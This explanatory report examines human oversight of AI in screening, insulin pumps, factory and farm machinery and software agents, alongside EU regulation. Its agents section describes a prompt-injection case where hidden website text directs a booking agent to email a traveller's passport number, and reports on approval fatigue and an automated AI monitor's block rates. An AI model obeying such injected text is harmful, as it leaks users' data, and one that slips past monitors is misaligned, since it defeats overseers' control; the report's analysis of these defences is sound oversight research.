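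The main measure was how many women later developed an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between two rounds of screening. Some of these are cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was enough to establish that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no increase in false alarms.

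MASAI supports replacing one of two radiologists with software. It doesn't support replacing both, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

### Losing the skill to check

Doctors may become worse at checking once they are used to the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during camera examinations of the bowel. The researchers counted how often experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without the AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

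A drop of six percentage points is worrying and probably too large to be chance. But this was an observational study, which compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so it can't show that the AI caused the drop. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. One of the study's own figures supports such explanations. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Either the doctors had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed too.

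The study also can't distinguish lost skill from a change of habit. A doctor used to waiting for a highlighted box might search less carefully on a day without one, but recover within a week. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it.

### Results that no doctor sees

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) ran the trial that led the American regulator to authorize its first autonomous diagnostic AI, an eye-screening system then called IDx-DR. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten ordinary clinics, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures. Specialists judged each patient's eyes from more detailed images. The software detected about 87% of patients with significant disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it, though later systems are probably better.

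At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 people have the disease, the software would miss 13 of them and wrongly refer 84 of the others. The 84 make an unnecessary visit to a specialist, who discovers the mistake, while the 13 go home for a year without anyone looking at their pictures. A human therefore checks only the referrals, where a mistake does less harm.

A missed case counts less against the software if the patient would otherwise not have been tested. In a randomised American trial by Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), 164 young people with diabetes either had an AI eye test during a normal clinic visit or were referred to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred.

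In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) estimated what would happen if software reported normal chest X-rays by itself. They ran a commercial system on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and compared its results with the judgment of chest specialists. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while the hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3%.

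The comparison favors the software, because the researchers had set it to flag even slight signs of abnormality. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would still have had to read more than nine images in ten. Radiologists also leave minor abnormalities out of their reports when these don't matter for the patient's treatment. Of the 130 images the software would have cleared, 10 were abnormal, and one of those showed a critical problem. The study used old images, and no patient's care depended on the result, so it can't show how a hospital would cope with the software's mistakes.

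### Whether a weaker checker adds safety

A doctor who checks software's reading of an image can add safety even if the software reads images better, because the doctor may make different mistakes.

Suppose the software misses 10 out of 100 patients with a disease, and a doctor working alone would miss 20. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the doctor will catch 8 of the 10 patients the software missed. If the software misses only the faintest cases, which are also the hardest for people, the doctor might catch one. The doctor is less accurate than the software in both scenarios, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether the doctor's check is useful. A hospital needs to know how often the doctor and the software miss the same patients.

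Breast screening provides some direct evidence of what a radiologist adds to AI. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) compared how well two radiologists and an AI system found cancers in mammograms from 55,581 women. The AI alone found 246 cancers, about as many as the 250 found by the two radiologists together. One radiologist and the AI found 261, so adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, or about one for every 3,700 women. In every arrangement, radiologists discussed the flagged images before calling anyone back, so even the AI "alone" had human help with false alarms.

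In that study, the radiologists gave their own reading before they saw the AI's. The mammography experiment suggests that people do much worse when they check a finished result instead. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing AI predictions to radiologists did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, and also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The paper concludes that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

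The two findings are consistent. A second reader can improve safety even if they are less accurate than the AI, provided they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A doctor who only confirms the AI's answer adds much less, and may add nothing if the confirmations also produce false alarms.

Even a useful check may not be the best use of a doctor's time. If software clears 10,000 X-rays, 10 of them wrongly, a radiologist who spends a minute rechecking each X-ray will work for 167 hours. If the radiologist catches half of the mistakes, each one caught will have taken 33 hours. In a hospital where patients with abnormal scans wait days for a report, spending those hours on their scans would probably help more people.

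Doctors' organisations object on different grounds. In a position paper on the EU's device rules, the German Medical Association (2026) argues that physicians are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment, so they must be able to oversee all of it, including the software's recommendations. It adds that they can't delegate this task, "especially not to AI". If that means a doctor must look at every result, it would rule out autonomous eye screening even where the alternative is no screening. It could also make a doctor answerable for thousands of results after a glance at each. It would be fairer to hold a named doctor responsible for deciding whether to use the software and for which kinds of patient, and for finding out how often it is wrong.

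### Checking every result or a sample

That last task calls for an audit, in which doctors re-read a sample of the results after the software has issued them. An audit is better than a check on each result at revealing a change in the software's performance, but unlike such a check, it mostly can't protect the patient concerned.

For example, suppose a hospital's software clears 2,000 X-rays a week, and a new scanner raises the share of cleared images with a missed abnormality to 1 in 100, or 20 patients a week. If radiologists audit 100 of the cleared images each week, their sample will include one of the 20 on average. The chance of sampling at least one missed case is 63% in the first week and 98% within four weeks. By then about 80 patients will have had the wrong result, but the hospital can stop using the software on that scanner and re-read the affected images.

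If radiologists checked every image instead, they could catch each missed case immediately. But if 20 radiologists shared the work, each would see about one error a week, and perhaps none would suspect the scanner. They would notice the pattern only if the hospital pooled their corrections.

Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If the software missed 2 serious cases in 10,000, an audit of 100 images a week would include about one missed case a year, too few to tell whether the rate had doubled. An auditor is more likely to catch such errors by choosing more images from new scanners, from patient groups on which the software has had little testing, and from cases it narrowly classed as normal.

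A re-reader may also miss what the software missed. Hospitals can find such misses by following up patients, as the MASAI trial did with interval cancers, but a cancer may take a year or two to appear. The sensible arrangement for an autonomous reader is probably a regular audit plus follow-up, with a doctor reading every image in the groups where the audit finds problems.

### The patient as overseer of an insulin pump

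Neither approving each dose change nor auditing the changes later would work by itself for an insulin pump whose software adjusts the dose every five minutes. There is no time for a person to approve each change, and an audit would come too late to help a patient whose blood sugar is falling. The patient has to notice the problem or respond to an alarm.

In most automated insulin pump systems, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and software predicts how the level will change and raises or lowers the flow of insulin. Most users still have to tell the pump when they eat. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested such a system in a six-month randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Among those who used it, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, an increase of about 2.4 hours a day. The control group, who had a sensor and a pump without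 automatic dosing, stayed at 59%.

Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, after the part that carries insulin into the body failed. The software can order a dose but may not detect whether the insulin reached the body. When it misses a failed delivery, the pump's record looks normal, and the patient's only sign of the problem is a glucose level that keeps rising.

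A faulty sensor is harder to notice. If it reads too high, the software gives too much insulin, and the patient sees the same wrong reading on the screen. A finger-prick test provides an independent measurement, but the patient needs a reason to take one. Stopping the pump doesn't undo a dose, because the insulin keeps working for hours, so the patient also has to eat sugar.

Patients have a much stronger motive to oversee their device than a technician or a bored remote worker, and they can often feel when something is wrong. But they have to oversee it for life, and they are asleep for a third of that time. As with the self-steering car, the trial measured the person and the software together. The patients had training and regular contact with the research team, so the trial doesn't establish that patients with less support would catch the same faults.

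### Two sets of rules for one device

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which leaves laboratory tests to a separate law, sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is generally at least Class IIa, and insulin pumps that measure and dose by themselves are Class III. A notified body must check all devices from Class IIa upwards before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that this requirement makes AI in such devices high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Some pumps may fall outside the Act because engineers wrote their dosing formulas entirely by hand, so the software might not count as AI.

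Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act's duties will apply directly to them from 2 August 2028, alongside the MDR. One assessment of the maker's device covers both laws. Under the amended Article 43(3), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the notified bodies that already assess devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, only about six months before those duties apply.

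The MDR and the AI Act overlap in what they require of makers. The MDR already requires makers to show that a device works, design it to reduce user error, and make it suitable for untrained people if patients will use it themselves. Article 14 of the AI Act adds that the people overseeing the AI must be able to do specific things, such as detect anomalies in it and reject its output. Article 14 needn't outlaw an AI reader that works without a doctor, because the oversight measures only have to suit the system's risks and autonomy. A maker could argue that an audit, a way to recall patients and the power to suspend the software are enough, but it is unclear whether an authority would agree.

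The AI Act's larger addition is Article 26, under which a hospital that uses a high-risk system is a deployer and must assign competent people to oversee it. According to the German Medical Association, the MDR has no concept of a deployer and no equivalent duties. As a private person, the pump's user falls outside both schemes.

### The proposed move to Section B

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out to revise the device laws. The European Parliament (2025) summarizes the proposal's aim as reducing the regulatory burden on manufacturers. One clause would move both device laws from Section A to Section B, which would end the direct application of Article 14.

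Negotiators on the Digital Omnibus, a separate law, argued over the same move in spring 2026. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament went further than the Commission and voted in March to shift every Section A law to Section B. The Council refused, and the deal of 7 May left medical devices in Section A, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the Omnibus did not withdraw the December proposal, and the trade association MedTech Europe responded to the deal by calling the revision of the device laws the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

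Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text of that revision. Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December 2026, health ministers agreed on a compromise from the Irish presidency of the Council, as Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports. That compromise is the Council's position for negotiations with Parliament.

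TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, responded the same day in *Medizinprodukte*, warning that the ministers' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks and lowering AI safety requirements. Its members earn money from such checks, and the warning doesn't prove that ministers kept the move to Section B. But fewer checks could affect oversight even without the move. If a type of software no longer needed a notified body at all, it would fail the second condition of Article 6(1) and stop being high-risk.

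Under the Commission's version, AI devices would still be high-risk in name. The MDR would gain one clause letting the Commission add requirements for new technologies, and another requiring it to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it does so. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, describes this as a power to adopt specific rules in future. Neither clause sets a deadline for using it. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign group's paper on the similar plan in Parliament, objects that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties.

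MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for the move. The specialists who already assess medical devices would check the AI requirements as part of the MDR's existing assessment. The association says it doesn't want to remove AI-specific duties. The plan is reasonable if those duties do reappear in device law, since these specialists know more about insulin or X-rays than a general AI assessor would. But the AI Act has provided for a single assessment covering both sets of requirements since its original 2024 version, so the move wouldn't spare makers a second one.

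The plan's weakest point is the hospital's role. The clause on AI refers to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Article 14 but not Article 26. If the Commission copied every requirement in that section into device law, a maker would have to build software that a radiologist could overrule, but no EU device rule would require the hospital to give a competent radiologist the time and authority to do it. National law and professional rules would fill part of that gap, but how much would vary by country.

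The German Medical Association wants legislators to drop the move or write the AI Act's duties, including the deployer's, into the MDR. If they do neither, it wants the clause to say "include" instead of "take into account" and to name human oversight and the deployer's duties. It also asks them to delay the move until the replacement rules are in force. The delay would add little burden for manufacturers, because the AI Act's duties don't start until August 2028. Without it, the move could take effect before then, and Article 14 would never have applied directly to a medical device.

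## Machines that learn or move on their own

In factories and on farms, AI is often there to catch people's mistakes, whereas doctors and patients are supposed to catch the AI's. For example, a camera system might monitor the floor around an industrial robot that lifts car doors and stop the robot when someone comes too close. It has to do this in time even if the worker is tired or looking at a phone. A driverless vehicle that weeds a vegetable field has a similar task while moving, because a farmhand or a dog may step in front of it.

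The main law for both is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes tractors, which have their own approval law, so a driverless tractor would come under different rules from the weeder.

### A stop that can't wait for a person

The camera system has to react while the worker is still far enough from the robot:

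*minimum distance* = *walking speed* × (*time to detect* + *time to stop*)

A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres before the arm is still if the software takes 0.1 seconds to detect them and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop. If the robot relied instead on a colleague with a stop button who took 1.5 seconds to react, the person would cover about 3 metres. Few factories have that much spare floor around every robot, and the colleague would have to stay alert all day.

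So nobody can usefully approve or supervise each protective stop. The Machinery Regulation still generally requires an emergency stop button, but only as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The maker can leave the button out if it wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time.

This complicates the AI Act's idea that an overseer should be able to override the AI. A worker should be able to stop the robot when the camera has missed someone. But if the worker could also keep the arm moving after the camera had detected a person, the camera could not reliably protect anyone. Workers should therefore be able to override the system only to put the robot in a safer state.

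Machinery law already forbids changes to a machine's settings, whether by operators or the machine itself, "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations". Someone repairing a robot may still need to move its arm with a protective device switched off. The usual solution is a lockable mode in which the arm moves only while the person holds down a control, and only under reduced-risk conditions.

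Workers can have a strong motive to bypass the camera. If dust triggers 40 false stops a shift and each lasts two minutes, the team loses 80 minutes of production. A maker who wants workers to leave the system on has to reduce false stops as well as failures to detect people.

### What a machine may learn

The Machinery Regulation has its own Annex I and Annex III, separate from the AI Act's. Its Annex I, in the European Union's 2026 consolidated text, lists the products that need stricter checks. Under point 5 of Part A, an independent body must assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and relies on machine learning to perform a safety function. Point 6 covers such systems when they are built into a machine. According to the recitals, this is justified because the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data can make harm more likely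 and more severe.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a camera system that learned to recognise people before sale and no longer changes. It does if the term includes any behaviour that came from machine learning, but not if the behaviour must still be evolving. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen neural network can no longer learn or evolve, but it arguably wasn't "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", since nobody programmed its rules for recognising a person.

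The answer matters because most makers would probably rather freeze a safety system than let it keep learning. If the narrow reading is right, the frozen camera system would probably come under Part B, which lists devices "designed to detect the presence of persons". Makers can assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Four associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and warehouse equipment complained about this uncertainty. They asked for a delay until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the meaning, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that independent assessment is crucial for such machines. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving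 a reason. The guidance was still pending in April, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), which governments, industry and unions attended.

For machines that do keep learning, section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets limits:

- **Task and space.** The control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The weeder may learn to recognise a new weed, but it must not teach itself to cross the farm track to reach more of them.
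- **Safety settings.** The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and learning must not change the settings or rules in a dangerous way. The robot's software couldn't halve its stopping distance because nobody had been hurt for a year.
- **Records of decisions.** The machine must be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of its safety software, and someone must keep each record for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions has to cover five years after each upload.
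- **Correction.** It must be "possible at all times to correct" the machine to keep it safe, perhaps by restoring an earlier version of the software.

The rule on safety settings may be less strict in practice than it sounds. A camera that learns to ignore a swinging cable causes fewer false stops, but it might also learn to ignore a person carrying one. The maker has to judge beforehand which changes "could" be dangerous, which is hard when the software's behaviour is hard to predict. The simplest way to comply is to let the machine learn its task but keep its safety functions fixed.

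The records also exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this rule does not give an injured worker or a union safety representative the right to see them.

### Oversight in design, maintenance and daily work

Even if people can't oversee each individual stop, they can oversee the camera system that triggers it. Its designers make the most important decisions, such as how far away it must detect someone and what it may learn. Their risk assessment must cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution that they can foresee at the time of sale. An independent assessor can challenge the designers' decisions without time pressure. This resembles what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight, except that the maker sets the terms instead of the user.

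The regulation requires makers to let users test the safety functions where applicable and to supply any special equipment they need to do so. Routine tests by maintenance staff are good at finding a system that has broken down but nearly useless for finding rare errors. Suppose people approach the robot 200 times a day, and the camera misses one approach in 10,000, or one every 50 days. A weekly test in which a technician pushes a dummy towards the robot 20 times has only a 0.2% chance of revealing this. If grease on the lens makes the camera miss one approach in five, the same test will reveal it about 99% of the time.

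Records are of limited help with rare errors, because when the software misses a person, its log shows an empty floor. A second sensor of a different kind, such as a pressure mat, would reveal the conflict with the log and could also stop the robot. For errors this rare, another machine probably provides better oversight than a person.

That leaves the worker beside the robot, who may notice that the arm is stopping later than it did last month, or that it never stops for someone in a dark jacket. The worker notices too late to correct any single stop, but this is still useful oversight if they can report the problem and somebody acts on it.

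The Machinery Regulation addresses the limits of human attention more realistically than the AI Act. Its section on ergonomics requires makers to reduce fatigue and stress by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The Tesla driver's job is close to this kind of monitoring. Where relevant, autonomous machines should also communicate what they are going to do and why. The same section lists "a machine-determined work rate" as something to avoid, which partly addresses AlgorithmWatch's concern that machinery law doesn't cover the pace of work. But the section governs the machine's design, so it wouldn't stop an employer from setting an exhausting schedule.

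### The remote supervisor of a driverless machine

The weeder is "autonomous mobile machinery" under the regulation because, in autonomous mode, it performs its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Its maker must protect people by fencing off the working area, fitting devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or doing both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. A fence is easier to trust but expensive around a large field.

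Such machines must also, "where relevant", have a supervisory function, which the regulation defines as "remote non permanent surveillance". Under section 3.2.4, the supervisor must receive enough information for "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. The information must also alert the supervisor to current or imminent situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention.

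The supervisor can see much more than they can control. The supervisory function lets them stop the machine, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state", but not steer it through its work. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active, though the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time.

Even when the supervisor gives an order, the control system must "perform the safety functions by itself". If the supervisor restarts the weeder without noticing a child behind it, the weeder must still detect the child and stay put. This sensibly guards against mistakes like the one in Austin, where a remote agent's wrong answer apparently sent a Waymo taxi past a school bus.

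The machine may accept commands only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when its protective devices are working. Read literally, this applies to stopping as well as starting, so if the weeder's obstacle sensor failed, the supervisor would lose the remote stop when it was most needed. The legislators are very unlikely to have meant this, and another provision requires that nothing impede automatic or manual stopping. A careful maker would have the weeder stop by itself whenever the sensor or the video link fails.

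The supervisor is too slow to prevent most collisions. At 2 metres a second, a weeder that detects a person in 0.2 seconds and takes another second to brake to a halt travels about 1.4 metres. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice an alert, look at the screen and press stop, the weeder travels 20 metres before it starts to brake. The supervisor is more useful for slower problems, such as a wheel sinking into mud or a gate left open.

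As with driverless taxis, an alert depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong. The farm supervisor has an advantage over Waymo's remote agents, who respond to requests from the car, because the law requires that the supervisor have a full view of the machine. But that view only helps if the supervisor looks at it, and section 3.2.4 sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A person who supervises 30 weeders and looks at each screen for ten seconds will see each machine once every five minutes.

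### Moving machinery to Section B

The AI Act originally listed machinery in Section A, so the Act's human oversight rule would have applied directly to the camera system and the weeder if they were high-risk. The European Union moved machinery to Section B in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Recital 42 of the Omnibus cites possible overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law, the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules.

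In exchange, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including those on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

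| Period | Main rules for AI in machinery |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The old Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on learning and autonomous machines |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same regulation, with added requirements that reflect the AI Act's |

Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. To be sure to meet the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers will need them much earlier to redesign anything. The Commission has started work, but it had apparently not published a draft by early December 2026.

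Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers that follow the AI Act's harmonised standards are presumed to meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. This has little practical effect at the moment, because those requirements and most of the standards don't exist yet. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

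### Simpler rules or weaker protection

Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules for each machine. Their case is stronger than for many other products because the Machinery Regulation already covers learning, autonomy and remote supervision in some detail. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the regulation's recitals, and a firm with 40 employees may have nobody who can reconcile two overlapping laws. EUROGIP expects the change to spare manufacturers a separate AI assessment, but the AI Act already allowed a single combined assessment, so the saving is likely to come from following one set of rules rather than from fewer inspections.

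Trade unions fear that workers will lose protections as the EU simplifies its AI rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026) make this case for ETUC in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

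They are right about standards but exaggerate in claiming that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Its rules on learning and records of decisions are AI-specific, although they may not cover a forklift camera that stopped learning before sale. The regulation has much less on the quality of training data. If the software had been trained on few pictures of people crouching or using wheelchairs, for example, the AI Act's data rules would address that gap directly.

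Separately from the transfer, the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for all products under Annex I to August 2028, so machinery would have waited just as long in Section A. Ståhl and Romani also describe this wait as a limbo created by the transfer, but the transfer creates a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. The Commission may well be late, since it missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk AI.

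Another union federation, industriAll Europe, opposed moving product laws to Section B during the negotiations, arguing that existing product safety law alone can't deal with the risks of AI. The final deal partly meets this objection, because the instruction for machinery, unlike the weaker one for cars and aircraft, has a deadline and requires a level of protection "consistent with" the Act. Anyone who wants to move medical devices to Section B could reasonably copy that wording.

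Like the plan for medical devices, the deal leaves out the deployer's duties in Article 26 of the AI Act. The weeder's maker may have to provide a clear screen and a working stop command, but the transferred rules don't prevent a farm from having one untrained person supervise 30 machines. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect people who use machines, so whether a farm can do this will depend on national workplace law.

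Accident figures could help settle how much protection workers need, but the European data are poor. The European Commission has hired a contractor to study accidents involving high-risk machinery. The April minutes mention inconsistent national data, limited detail and different reporting methods, and give no figures for industrial robots. Participants also wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident. That will be especially hard for AI, because the injury can be the same whether a camera failed to detect someone or a worker had switched it off. The Commission planned to present the results at the group's next meeting, provisionally on 22 October 2026.

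## AI agents built into software

Unlike a driverless weeder, which does one task in one field, an AI agent in a browser, office program or phone may get a new task every few minutes, and nobody sets out its steps in advance. It can't physically hit a person as the weeder could, but it can spend money, send messages and delete files. The user is supposed to oversee the agent, but often uses it in order to do something else while it works.

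### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose someone in Hamburg tells a browser agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for a conference on 12 March, for no more than €400. The agent has two main parts. A language model produces text, and an ordinary program around it gives the model access to tools, such as a flight search, a web browser and a payment form. They work in a loop:

1. The model receives the goal and a list of the tools, and drafts a plan.
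2. It writes a tool call, which is a short instruction such as "search for flights from Hamburg to Lisbon on 11 March".
3. The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next.
4. The model writes another call based on that result. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or stops to ask the user something.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses the term "execution path" for the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. The same agent can take different paths on the same task, and the paper reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A tester therefore can't check every path before the product goes on sale.

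Agents can also be good at most of a job and very bad at the rest. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better at Anthropic, then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation.

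Because the program carries out the calls, its maker can insert a check before any of them. The check can be a question to the user, a fixed rule or a second AI system.

### Approving a flight booking

A cautious maker could have the agent ask before every step, but most steps in the Lisbon booking don't need it:

| Step | Possible mistake | Can the user undo it? | Sensible approval |
|---|---|---|---|
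| Plan the trip | Arriving after the conference starts | Yes, nothing has happened yet | Ask once |
| Search for flights | Missing a cheaper one | Yes | None |
| Enter passport details | Giving them to a fraudulent site | No | Ask if the site is unfamiliar |
| Pay | Buying the wrong ticket | Only by cancelling, often at a cost | Always ask |
| Add the flight to a calendar | Entering the wrong time | Yes | None |
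| Email the organisers | Giving the wrong arrival time | No, but a correction may be enough | Show a draft |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* draws a similar line between drafts that a person can still change and payments, which are costly to undo. It also distinguishes a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses at a certain step, from an escalation, where the agent stops because it is unsure or has reached a limit. If the cheapest flight costs €430 and that is over budget, for example, the agent should escalate and ask whether to book it anyway. A checkpoint is safer for payments and other steps where a mistake would be expensive, because the agent pauses even if it has misunderstood the task and shows no doubt.

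Users can judge an action only by the information they see when they approve it. If an agent booking a flight just asks "Pay €380?", the user can object to the price but can't tell whether the flight is on the wrong day. The user needs to see the dates, airports, baggage allowance and refund terms together, ideally on the airline's own page rather than in the agent's summary.

Some problems aren't visible in any single step an agent takes. In an attack known as prompt injection, a travel website might contain hidden text that instructs the agent to email the traveller's passport number to another address. Reading a website is harmless, and so is sending most emails, so a user who sees only a request to send an email may not realise that the instruction came from the website.

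### Longer tasks and longer runs

METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete by itself in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

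The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

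METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with checkable answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts estimates derived from METR's results at 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. Both sets of figures could be right, because a model may do well on a clearly specified test and badly in an office where many instructions are unwritten, but the companies' figures matter more for products.

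Even METR's measure gives a reason for oversight. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its 27-hour tasks, and the user has to find out which ones failed. That may mean checking work that would have taken a skilled person more than three working days.

A time horizon measures what a model can do, not how long people let it work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence of how long people let Claude Code, the company's programming agent, work alone. The median run, from when the agent starts to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

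The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company takes this as a sign that the increase came not only from better models but also from users gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks. This supports the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy is partly a choice separate from capability. The figures are now almost a year old, and some companies have since gone much further. Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning.

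### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm test what happens when a request is harmful.

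The firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

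The time that approvals take helps to explain this. If an agent asks for approval 150 times a day, a user who spends 30 seconds on each request needs 75 minutes, while one who spends two seconds needs five. The faster user gets more done, and on almost every day nothing goes wrong. People stop watching reliable machines for the same reason, but here the software also interrupts them each time.

Many users had turned off some or all permission requests themselves. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A product that asks for permission too often can therefore end up with less oversight than one that rarely asks.

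Anthropic responded by replacing most of the approval requests with an automated check. A second AI system examines each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The check became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

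The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught 6 that it had missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, though the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also sells the product, and users can get more work out of it when they don't have to stop for approvals. Its article doesn't report how often the automated check blocks harmless commands, so readers can't tell how much of the 89% comes from good judgment and how much from caution.

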